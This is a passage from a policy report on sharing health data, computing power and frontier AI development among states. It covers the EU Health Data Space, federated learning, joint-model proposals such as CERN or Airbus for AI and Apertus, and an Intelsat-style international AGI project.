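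Each body checks that the purpose is on the law's list, that the data is necessary and proportionate to it, and that the applicants are qualified and can prevent misuse. It also considers risks to defence and public security. The researchers will probably want pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names but someone with the key could still identify a patient. To get these, they must explain why anonymised data would not be enough.

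A body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more. The hospitals then have up to three months to deliver the data, or six if the body extends the deadline. After that, the body normally has two months to make the data available. The whole process could take eight months without extensions and fourteen with them.

Under the first of two special routes, public health authorities get a decision within two months, or three if the access body needs longer. Under the second, countries may let trusted hospitals assess requests for their own data and supply it themselves. The hospital has two months to make a proposal and the access body has two more to decide, so the basic time limit for this simplified procedure is four months, longer than for the ordinary one.

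The researchers log in to a secure processing environment to work with the records, which are never sent to them. Only the people named in the permit can use this computer system, and only with the data the permit covers. The access body must log what they do and have the system audited regularly. The three countries may agree to put their data in a single environment run by the European Commission. Otherwise the team might have to work in three separate ones.

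Before any results leave the environment, the access body reviews the files and releases only non-personal data, so it could release a table of survival rates by age group but not a list of patients. The university pays fees and must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. The permit lasts up to ten years and can be renewed once for up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

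### Opt-outs, penalties and dates

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. Someone who opts out a week after the Finnish decision could therefore stay in the heart-failure dataset for ten years.

Countries may also pass laws that override the opt-out for public bodies or organisations working on their behalf, so patients' control over their data will depend partly on where they live. Such an override is allowed only if the data is necessary for public health, policy-making, official statistics or research of important public interest, and the applicant has no other timely and effective way to get it.

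National access bodies enforce the rules on users and data holders. They can revoke a permit and exclude a user from the system for up to five years. The regulation sets fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's turnover for less serious breaches, and up to €20 million or 4% for the most serious. These penalties are stronger than those in most international data-sharing arrangements, and exclusion may worry a research company more than a fine. The penalties are still untested, because most of the rules do not apply yet.

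The timetable is slow. Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted* gives the 2029 and 2031 dates, and a leaflet by SPMS (2025), the agency that runs the Portuguese health service's computer systems, lists 2035 among the milestones.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's application forms and security rules |
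| March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most types of data |
| March 2031 | Secondary use extends to the remaining types, such as genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can start to join HealthData@EU |

A team that applied on the first possible day and met no delays would see its data near the end of 2029.

### Training AI on health records

The regulation explicitly allows users to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems, in research related to health or care. A company can use the data to train a product it intends to sell, but not for advertising, setting someone's insurance premium, or developing harmful products such as tobacco.

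Developers of general-purpose chatbots would struggle to benefit much from the system. They usually want as much data as possible, but an access body is allowed to release only the data needed for a stated health purpose. They would also have to train their models inside the secure environment, which would need enough AI chips for the job.

It is less clear whether the finished model could leave. The Health Data Space regulation's download rule lets users take out only non-personal data and sets no separate test for models. A trained model is a large file of numbers, but models sometimes memorise training examples closely enough for an outsider to extract them. The EU's data protection authorities advised in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Access bodies that are too lax could let patients' details leave inside a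 model, but permission to train will be of little use if they are too strict. The Commission's security rules, due in March 2027, would be a good place to settle this.

### Sharing text is easier

The Alliance for Language Technologies, which the European Commission set up in 2024 at the request of a group of EU states, pools language data. It is a separate legal entity based in Villers-Cotterêts, in northern France, and an assembly of member states governs it. The members want to collect enough text and speech in European languages to build good language models, including for languages with too few speakers to attract commercial developers. States could also use the data to train a model jointly.

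Newspapers, parliamentary debates and radio archives are mostly public already, so the main legal problem is copyright. EU law lets research organisations copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them. Others may do so too unless the rights holder has objected. Once the alliance has permission, it can give developers a copy to train on using their own machines, which is much more convenient than a secure environment. The alliance can't get the copy back, which is an acceptable risk for parliamentary debates but would not be for psychiatric records.

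### Leaving the data at home

Federated learning is a way to train one model on data in many places without collecting it. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). With hospitals as the participants, it works like this:

1. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model.
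2. Each hospital trains its copy for a short time on its own patients, which changes the numbers inside the model.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed numbers, or the differences from the starting model. The records stay where they are.
4. The coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the new version. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

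Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, and after one round of training they have set the same number in the model to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. The new value is the average weighted by patient numbers, 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.27. The smallest hospital's result was very different, perhaps because its patients are different, but it had only a tenth of the weight. Similarly, a small country could take part for years and get a model that mostly suits its larger neighbours.

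The method works at scale. In *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection* (2022), Sarthak Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33% better than one trained on public scans alone at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target. The comparison shows the value of more data, but it does not show that federated training is as good as pooling all the scans in one place.

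Hospitals using this method don't have to send records abroad or trust one central database, but their updates can still reveal information about patients. For example, a simple model might predict a risk score by multiplying a patient's age by one number and adding another. When the model is trained on a single patient, the standard training rule computes a correction for each number. The correction for the added number is proportional to the prediction error, and the correction for the multiplier is proportional to that error times the patient's age. If the corrections are 0.5 and 31, anyone who sees both can divide 31 by 0.5 and learn that the patient is 62.

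Real updates combine data from many patients over many training steps, which makes it much harder to reconstruct the training data. But in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and text from gradients computed on small batches.

Secure aggregation reduces this risk. Two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random, but the number cancels out when the coordinator adds the updates together. But the coordinator can no longer inspect individual updates, so it is harder to catch a hospital that sends bad ones, by mistake or on purpose.

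The finished model can also leak information about patients. An attacker may be able to tell whether a certain patient was in the training data, because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Differential privacy limits this by capping each patient's influence on the model and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, usually most for small groups and rare diseases.

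Inconsistent data formats are a more mundane problem. If one country records blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, the same patient's figures differ by a factor of 18, and the coordinator can't open the files to see why the model is failing. Hospitals have to agree on formats in advance, and the EHDS will help by requiring them to describe their datasets in a common catalogue. The two approaches could also be combined, with national access bodies exchanging model updates between their secure environments, though researchers would still need permits.

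### The Kyoto Vision

The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a declaration the United States launched in October 2026, makes a much looser promise of shared data. Sixteen other countries endorsed it, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The declaration, which refers to AI as "super intelligence", commits its signatories to expanding researchers' access to AI tools, scientific data, computing infrastructure and experimental facilities, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

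They also committed to maintaining standards of reproducibility and transparency and to recognising negative and null results, according to EcoPortal's *EE. UU. y otros 16 países respaldan la Visión de Kioto* (2026). Recognising these results could be useful for AI, because journals publish few failed experiments, so a model that learns from published papers is trained mostly on successes.

The Vision is one page long. *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026) points out that the Vision commits its signatories to nothing specific. The Vision creates no fund or access body and has no penalties, so a Chilean laboratory could not use it to demand data from an American one. Its effect on data access will depend on what each government does domestically.

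Most public criticism of the Vision concerns its links to a White House report whose proposals would send a smaller share of American research money through universities. *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ* (Rønning, 2026) reports that the head of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters has urged Norway to reject the Vision for this reason. By late October, Norway had not decided whether to join, and the White House had said Norway could join later.

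### Consent, unequal benefit and control

Under the EHDS, health records are available for research unless the patient objects. Critics say that silence is not consent, especially when the records may be used by a drug company in another country. Supporters reply that requiring consent in advance would leave out the many people who never answer. If these people differ from the rest in age, income or health, a model trained without their records could work badly for them.

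That argument is good as long as few people opt out. In 2021 the English health service announced a plan to collect family doctors' records for research and gave patients a few weeks to object. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the government shelved the plan. In a later pilot, researchers explored whether a data trust could persuade some of these patients to share their data. Access bodies might avoid another mass opt-out by telling patients early and clearly who is using their data and why. They could also borrow from data trusts by giving patients' representatives a say in decisions.

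The benefits of shared data may also go mainly to those who already have computers and skilled staff. The International Science Council's *Data and AI for Science* (2025) warns that biased datasets and unequal access to infrastructure could widen the gaps in science. The council's president, Robbert Dijkgraaf, asked in Beijing in October 2026 whether open science was still the right approach when AI systems can use the same data. Chaube (2026), in *A Better Future for Science?*, would keep open science but asks who benefits from it and how communities can retain a say in how their data is used.

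The EHDS gives the public published results and possibly better treatments. Patients and hospitals get no share of the profits, though hospitals can recover some of their costs through fees. Researchers outside the EU get less, because their access depends on whether their own country gives Europeans comparable access. The law firm Skadden (2025) found that no country had met this test by June 2025.

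Countries that supply health data could seek a fairer exchange by asking for free use of the resulting models, and they would have a stronger position as a group. There is a precedent in the sharing of flu samples. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected companies to use them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011, members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system in which manufacturers that receive such samples promise vaccines or other benefits in return.

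The state where the data is stored also has power over it, because its courts can order disclosure and its parliament can change the law. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) advises governments to agree beforehand on which laws apply, who can physically enter the building, and how to withdraw. It cites Estonia's "digital embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonian government data under agreed legal protections. Luxembourg could still cut off the data centre's electricity, but Estonia would lose only a backup.

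Under the EHDS, each country's access body decides on that country's data. This gives governments more control than a central database would, but it also means that an application for data from three countries can receive three different decisions. The regulation requires personal data in secure processing environments to stay in the EU or in a country whose data protection the Commission considers adequate. US authorities might still obtain the data if an American cloud company runs the system, because US law can oblige American companies to hand over data they control abroad. Governments could reduce this risk by using European operators or by keeping the encryption keys themselves.

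An exit clause can let a state that leaves a data pool withdraw its records, but models already trained on those records will still reflect them unless the models' owners retrain them without that data.

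## A frontier model built jointly by mid-sized states

States that share computers and data could use them to train a model together, though no group of states has yet trained a frontier model this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the main case for trying in November 2025, in a blueprint by 29 authors, most of them in Europe and Canada. They argue that mid-sized states need a frontier model of their own and can build one if they work together. A country that runs its public services on American or Chinese AI depends on foreign suppliers, who could copy its data or cut it off, but avoiding foreign AI may leave it behind economically and militarily.

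Suppliers can cut countries off. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer cheaper protection. Nobody can take back a copy that a government already has, though the licence may forbid some uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, forbids most military uses. The Oxford group worries more about future models. Once open models could seriously help attackers, security agencies would press developers to stop releasing them, and countries that relied on them would be left with old ones.

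### What the members would share

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not specify which countries would join the project, only that they would be "AI bridge powers", its term for mid-sized states. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and those that gave more could receive wider rights to use and license the results. The project would have fewer main sites than members, so that enough leading researchers could work together.

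The economic argument rests on the difference between training and inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay that summarises the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Members would split the cost of training. Each would then run the model at home, at a cost that depends on how much its own people use it.

Most training data is already public, so members would mainly share the cost of cleaning it and paying experts to label examples. They would run many small experiments and a few large training runs. They would bet on better reasoning and on reliability, which the initiative considers an unmet need in high-value industries, rather than try to outspend American companies. That bet succeeds only if the leading companies neglect reliability, and they have strong commercial reasons not to.

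The initiative proposes that appointed managers make quick decisions under the supervision of member states. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. But the blueprint has no voting rule, total budget or timetable, and no penalty for a member that stops paying or leaks the model. Brookings proposes more specific rules for a similar coalition, in which a supermajority would approve major allocations so that no single member could dominate or block decisions. Members that stopped contributing would lose access to shared computing and models, and no member could divert shared assets to its own projects.

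The initiative estimates the cost of keeping up by starting from $480 million for the most expensive training run of 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 a year, the average growth since 2016. This gives $6.6 billion for a run in 2028, and the computing cluster for it would cost about $21 billion. These figures cover only one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may need several runs a year. The initiative advises caution about the method, and its estimates may well be too low. It puts a leading run in 2026 at about $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion.

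### The training-compute calculation

In 90 days (7.8 million seconds), 100,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, would perform 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The 40% is an assumption, but the share of peak speed achieved in training has been measured on a public supercomputer. Swiss institutions trained Apertus, an open language model, on Alps, whose chips have about the same peak speed as an H100. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put the training of the larger version at 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. With 4,096 chips running, each processed 723 tokens a second, which required about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, or a third of peak.

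Machines also fail and need restarting. Allowing for this, the team estimates that the whole run would take about 90 days on the same chips, an average of 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would perform 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, about half the first estimate. A cluster that big might average less per chip, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows.

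The table applies both speeds to Europe's public computers and the planned gigafactories. The last row assumes that all seven gigafactories expand to their minimum size and that public buyers control a third of the computing time, which is about the most they can expect.

| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | 90-day run at 40% of peak (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) | 90-day run at the pace of Apertus (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) |
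| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER, the whole machine | 24,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| One large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| One large gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| A third of all seven gigafactories | 200,000 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its rough estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, is 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. JUPITER's owners could probably train a model on the scale of Claude 3.7 Sonnet today if they gave up the whole machine for three months. With a third of the gigafactories, they could roughly match Grok 4.

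But the gigafactories will not open before 2028. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Three more years at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 to about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028, a hundred times what the public third of the gigafactories could do in 90 days. Even runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are no longer rare. The first was in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates from the trend that there will be about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

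Growth may slow, and larger models are not always better. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though it was larger than both. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. This supports the bet on new ideas over scale. However, companies find better methods by running huge numbers of experiments, which also take compute, so a coalition that could afford one large run would still lack the compute to design it well.

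The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that existing and planned computers were likely to be enough for frontier models "in the next few years", though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It was counting on five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, and on more than €20 billion in EU commitments. The tender that followed offers at most €10 billion of public money and lets large sites open with 40,000 chips. The sites will be in several countries, so a joint run would have to wait for one operator to free enough chips or split the training between data centres. French and British researchers are working on split training, which is possible but less efficient. On present plans, the members could probably train a model as large as the leading models of 2025, but not until 2028 or later.

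### Where the researchers are

The initiative's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It used the Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" in October 2025 and counted anyone who met either condition, including, for example, an Indian-born scientist who has worked in California for twenty years or an American who works in Toronto. The other 13 are Americans and Chinese who work in one of the two countries.

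The figure shows that many leading researchers have some tie to another country, but not how many live in one or would move back. Citation counts also favor old and widely read papers, while many of the people who build frontier models today publish little because their employers keep the methods secret.

The initiative hopes to "call home" a large share of these researchers, perhaps most, with high salaries, frontier-scale computers and a mission they believe in. Some prominent researchers dislike working behind closed doors for shareholders. The initiative also cites Meta, which had plenty of computing power and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta responded by offering enormous pay, and a public project would have to compete with that.

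### CERN for AI

People call almost any large public AI project a "CERN for AI." Strictly, the term means a laboratory that states fund and govern together, like the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN has 25 member states, which pay roughly in proportion to national income. Each has one vote on the Council, and a simple majority settles most questions. The founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and obliges CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

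Those rules suit physics because a discovery like the Higgs boson can't be sold, so the members had little reason to fight over ownership, and no company was building a rival collider. A frontier model is a product worth billions, and companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere would have to compete with it or build on it. Governments that were asked to contribute several billion euros each would probably also want votes in proportion to their money, as in EuroHPC's gigafactories.

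Publishing results would also be harder than at CERN. AI developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents, and releasing a model that can help people make weapons gives that help to everyone. A laboratory with staff from a dozen countries would struggle to keep such a model secret, but if it succeeded, it would lose the openness that attracts scientists to CERN. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also lists stronger armed forces among the benefits of its plan, an aim that CERN's convention would not allow.

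CERN also works slowly. Its Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. Physicists still use it, whereas a cluster of AI chips is out of date within about five years. Members of a joint AI project would therefore need to agree on a new multibillion-euro purchase several times in the life of one collider.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed European plan. It proposes an institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The plan uses CERN's name but not its structure, and takes its research model from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to fund outside teams. In-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration or tight security. The research would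 include making AI reliable, understanding how models work internally, and building large systems, applications and hardware.

The EU, member states and companies would fund the institution, which could also earn money from licences and from renting out spare computing. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A board of member representatives would keep ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Later members could join at lower tiers without access to the most sensitive technology. The institution would be a Joint Undertaking, like EuroHPC, so the EU would not need a new treaty.

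European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024. The Commission has instead funded the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which links existing centres across the continent, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. The core of RAISE is €107 million in research grants, about a third of 1% of what Petropoulos and colleagues proposed. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that the plan includes another €600 million for access to gigafactories.

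RAISE began in November 2025. In June 2026 it was still in its pilot phase and looking for scientists to join its advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Its main purpose is to help scientists in fields such as biology and climate research use AI. That may be a good use of its funding, but the funding is not enough to build a frontier model.

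### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" that would unite national laboratories and companies from countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. The name refers to Airbus, which began in the late 1960s, when European aircraft makers were individually too small to compete with Boeing. Governments provided money and early orders, and each country specialised in part of the aircraft. An "Airbus for AI" would therefore be a company with products to sell.

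The partners would share computing capacity and jointly carry out the first and most expensive stage of training. They would also share a brand and one product for developers. Each national partner would then adapt the model to its own languages and run it in local data centres.

Tan and colleagues think research consortia have the wrong incentives. The EU has funded several that train language models, including OpenEuroLLM, and national laboratories have built others. Their staff are good at research but lack investors and experience in selling products, so governments end up with models that few people use. State-supported companies also struggle. In July 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France, while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market. A successful company may also be sold abroad. Finland's Silo AI used public supercomputers and was later sold to the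 American chipmaker AMD.

The first steps are deliberately small. Ten people would spend three months building a first product from existing open models, using about 100,000 chip-hours worth some $150,000. The project would begin with two laboratories, or at most four, and test demand before anyone spent $2 billion on training. The company would have no permanent national quotas, since these would reward politics over competence, and it would have a plan for an orderly shutdown if it failed.

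This is cheaper to try than a new laboratory, and a failure would do less damage. But the first product would leave the coalition just as dependent on models that others had trained. Governments would also find it hard to give up national quotas for the work. Airbus divided its work among its member countries, which is a large part of why their parliaments kept paying for it.

### Apertus

Public institutions have trained one large model in the open, though not a frontier one. Researchers from ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. It also published the data, the code and the model,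 so anyone can inspect how Apertus was made. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list contributors from Swiss institutions and only one foreign institution, in Austria.

The final run of the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that experiments brought the total to perhaps 10 million, and that about 20 researchers worked mainly on the project for six months while 80 others helped. They estimate that the computing would cost $36–100 million at commercial prices of $6–10 per chip-hour. At the $1.50 that Tan and colleagues assume, it would cost $9–15 million. A small rich country can afford either amount if it already has the machine.

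Sharing that machine with other scientists caused problems. When the team checked websites for opt-outs, the traffic looked so much like a cyberattack that internet providers raised the alarm and might have blocked the whole centre. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing the text slowed file access for other users. The centre could move chips from other users to the project to meet its deadline, which is easier when one country owns the computer. Engineers from two American companies, NVIDIA and HPE, also worked on the project.

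Apertus is far behind the frontier. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while GPT-5 scored above 92%. Grok 4 took about 74 times as much compute to train as Apertus. Sanders and Schneier compare Apertus with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. They estimate from past comparisons that people might still prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time. That may be true of short chats, but the gap is probably wider in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin everything after it.

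Apertus 1.5 can handle images and audio, and it reasons better than the previous version. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*. Control over the model matters more for this work than a slightly higher test score.

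An international coalition formed around Apertus, but it pooled computing to run the finished model rather than to train it. Public AI, a non-profit project that lets anyone use Apertus online, had 115,000 chip-hours for September 2025 on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That equals about 160 chips running all month, or 2% of the chip-hours in the final training run. The partners included Amazon and public computing centres in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia.

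The service depends on donated computing. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* describes plans to add advertising, paid tiers and contributions from governments. The coalition shows that public bodies in several countries can run a shared service, but it does not show that they could agree on a training run, which costs far more and requires them to decide what the model should learn. AI Singapore plans a middle course between the two, building its next model for South-East Asian languages on top of Apertus.

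Schlag and his colleagues avoided much of this politics by keeping control themselves. They wrote a charter of Swiss values for Apertus and tested it on about 140 residents, who mostly agreed with it. Sanders and Schneier point out that Swiss politicians and voters have less say over Apertus than over a public electricity company. The developers of a joint model costing billions could not expect the same freedom from political control.

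### Specialising, aligning or buying together

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, expects that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader", though sharing could give it some autonomy and bargaining power. It describes three alternatives to sharing. A state can specialise in something that everyone needs, as the Netherlands has with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can align with the United States or China in exchange for access, as the United Arab Emirates did by joining Stargate, the American data centre project. Or it can hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with its own systems for critical uses, as Japan does.

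Each alternative has drawbacks. A state that specialises can lose its leading company to a foreign buyer, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the United States claims authority over some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. An aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change. Hedging needs skilled staff to make rival systems work together, and may annoy all the suppliers. Still, all three cost much less than a frontier programme, and a state can combine them, as Japan does by hedging while keeping its strength in robotics.

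The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replies that a joint project need not lead the field to be worthwhile. Even if it fell short, its members would have better data, trained staff and computers they could use for other things. Much of the spending would be useful in this way, but this is a weaker argument for the project than the original one, because by the initiative's own account only a model that competes with the frontier would free the members from choosing between dependency and weakness.

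Brookings doubts that European governments can act together quickly enough, because they compete over who will host the computers, whose company will lead and who will get the jobs. It contrasts Airbus, which had capital, customers with firm orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no rival to the American companies. Brookings proposes a narrower plan than the Oxford one, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less established and buyers may refuse a Chinese system on security grounds.

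Governments would help most as customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the maximum public money for gigafactories, and a binding promise to spend part of that on the coalition's products would help companies borrow. Brookings admits that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars and that the available funds are in the tens of billions. The plan would also not end dependence on the United States, because Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings would start from, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

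Washington might also object. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. The draft did not name China, so it could also apply to a coalition of American allies. It is not known whether the State Department sent the letter.

### Another developer in the race

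If the coalition succeeded, it would add another developer at the frontier. Rivals might respond by moving faster and testing less, which is the danger Dennis and colleagues describe when a lagging state catches up. More people in more countries would also hold the details of a powerful model, giving spies more chances to steal it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* rejects the idea of a race and proposes that Europe start from documented public needs, which may not call for a frontier model at all.

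The Oxford group replies that a public project would not have to chase profits or market share, so it could be careful. If its caution attracted scarce researchers, companies might have to improve their own practices to keep their staff. A single government could also decide to keep the technology from everyone else more easily than members with different interests could agree to do so. Tan and colleagues add that a consortium can reach the necessary scale without putting one country in control.

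Governments can feel competitive pressure even without shareholders. The blueprint's case for acting now is that latecomers risk lasting weakness, and a finance minister who has paid for a frontier model on those grounds will not want to wait another six months for tests. The blueprint contains no commitment to stop a training run or a release, or to allow outside checks, but members could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on test results that would require a stop and by giving outsiders the right to check those results.

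Judging by the compute figures, the coalition would for some years be too far behind to put much pressure on the leading companies. The risk of such pressure would grow if the coalition found a much more efficient way to train models, as the Oxford group wants it to bet on doing.

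## An advanced AI project led by the United States with its allies

Some proposals would have the United States and its allies build the most advanced AI together and leave little room for anyone else to try, rather than add another developer to the race. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote this proposal, the most specific of its kind, for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The proposal includes a draft treaty.

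### Shares and votes

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have companies that chipmaking depends on. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though TSMC is based there, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. China, Taiwan and other countries could buy shares, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

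The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. Votes would also be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow and when to release it.

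If only shares that carry votes count, the United States could meet the two-thirds voting threshold alone. It would have 52 of at most 77 votes, or at least 67.5%, until later members bought in. The same would be true if companies bought all of the remaining 23%. The founders' agreement would then be the only check on Washington, and the draft treaty does not include that agreement.

### Limits on everyone else

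Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. They would also have to let the project verify that they were not giving the model the ability to automate AI research. MacAskill worries that a model with that ability could start an "intelligence explosion", in which each model helps build a better one until the result is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

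The limit is only twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the leading companies have already passed it. The project could raise or lower the limit.

The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts the earlier arrival because a developer far ahead of its rivals could stop for months at the most dangerous point without losing its lead.

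Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed under the limit and did not attack members. Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the profits from the 10% stake, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the project's profits. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

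### Keeping the model from thieves and from each other

Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of each founding country would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them after building AGI. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, that the United States might not accept this. Each founding country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

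The project would also encrypt the model so that unlocking it would require at least two-thirds of the founders. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets a different point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, two points are enough to find the crossing, but one point reveals nothing about it. A fifth-degree curve takes six points, so any six of the nine founders could recover the key, but no group of five could.

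This would protect a stored model better than a running one. In most systems a model must be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy it.

### The satellite precedent

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them on their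 own.

The talks to create Intelsat took only two years. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The founders had agreed to renegotiate their initial terms, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill's treaty would likewise be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

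The United States accepted those terms in 1964 partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink. If it expected its lead in AI to grow, it would have much less reason to give up votes later. AGI would also matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so governments would be more reluctant to share it.

### Compared with the alternatives

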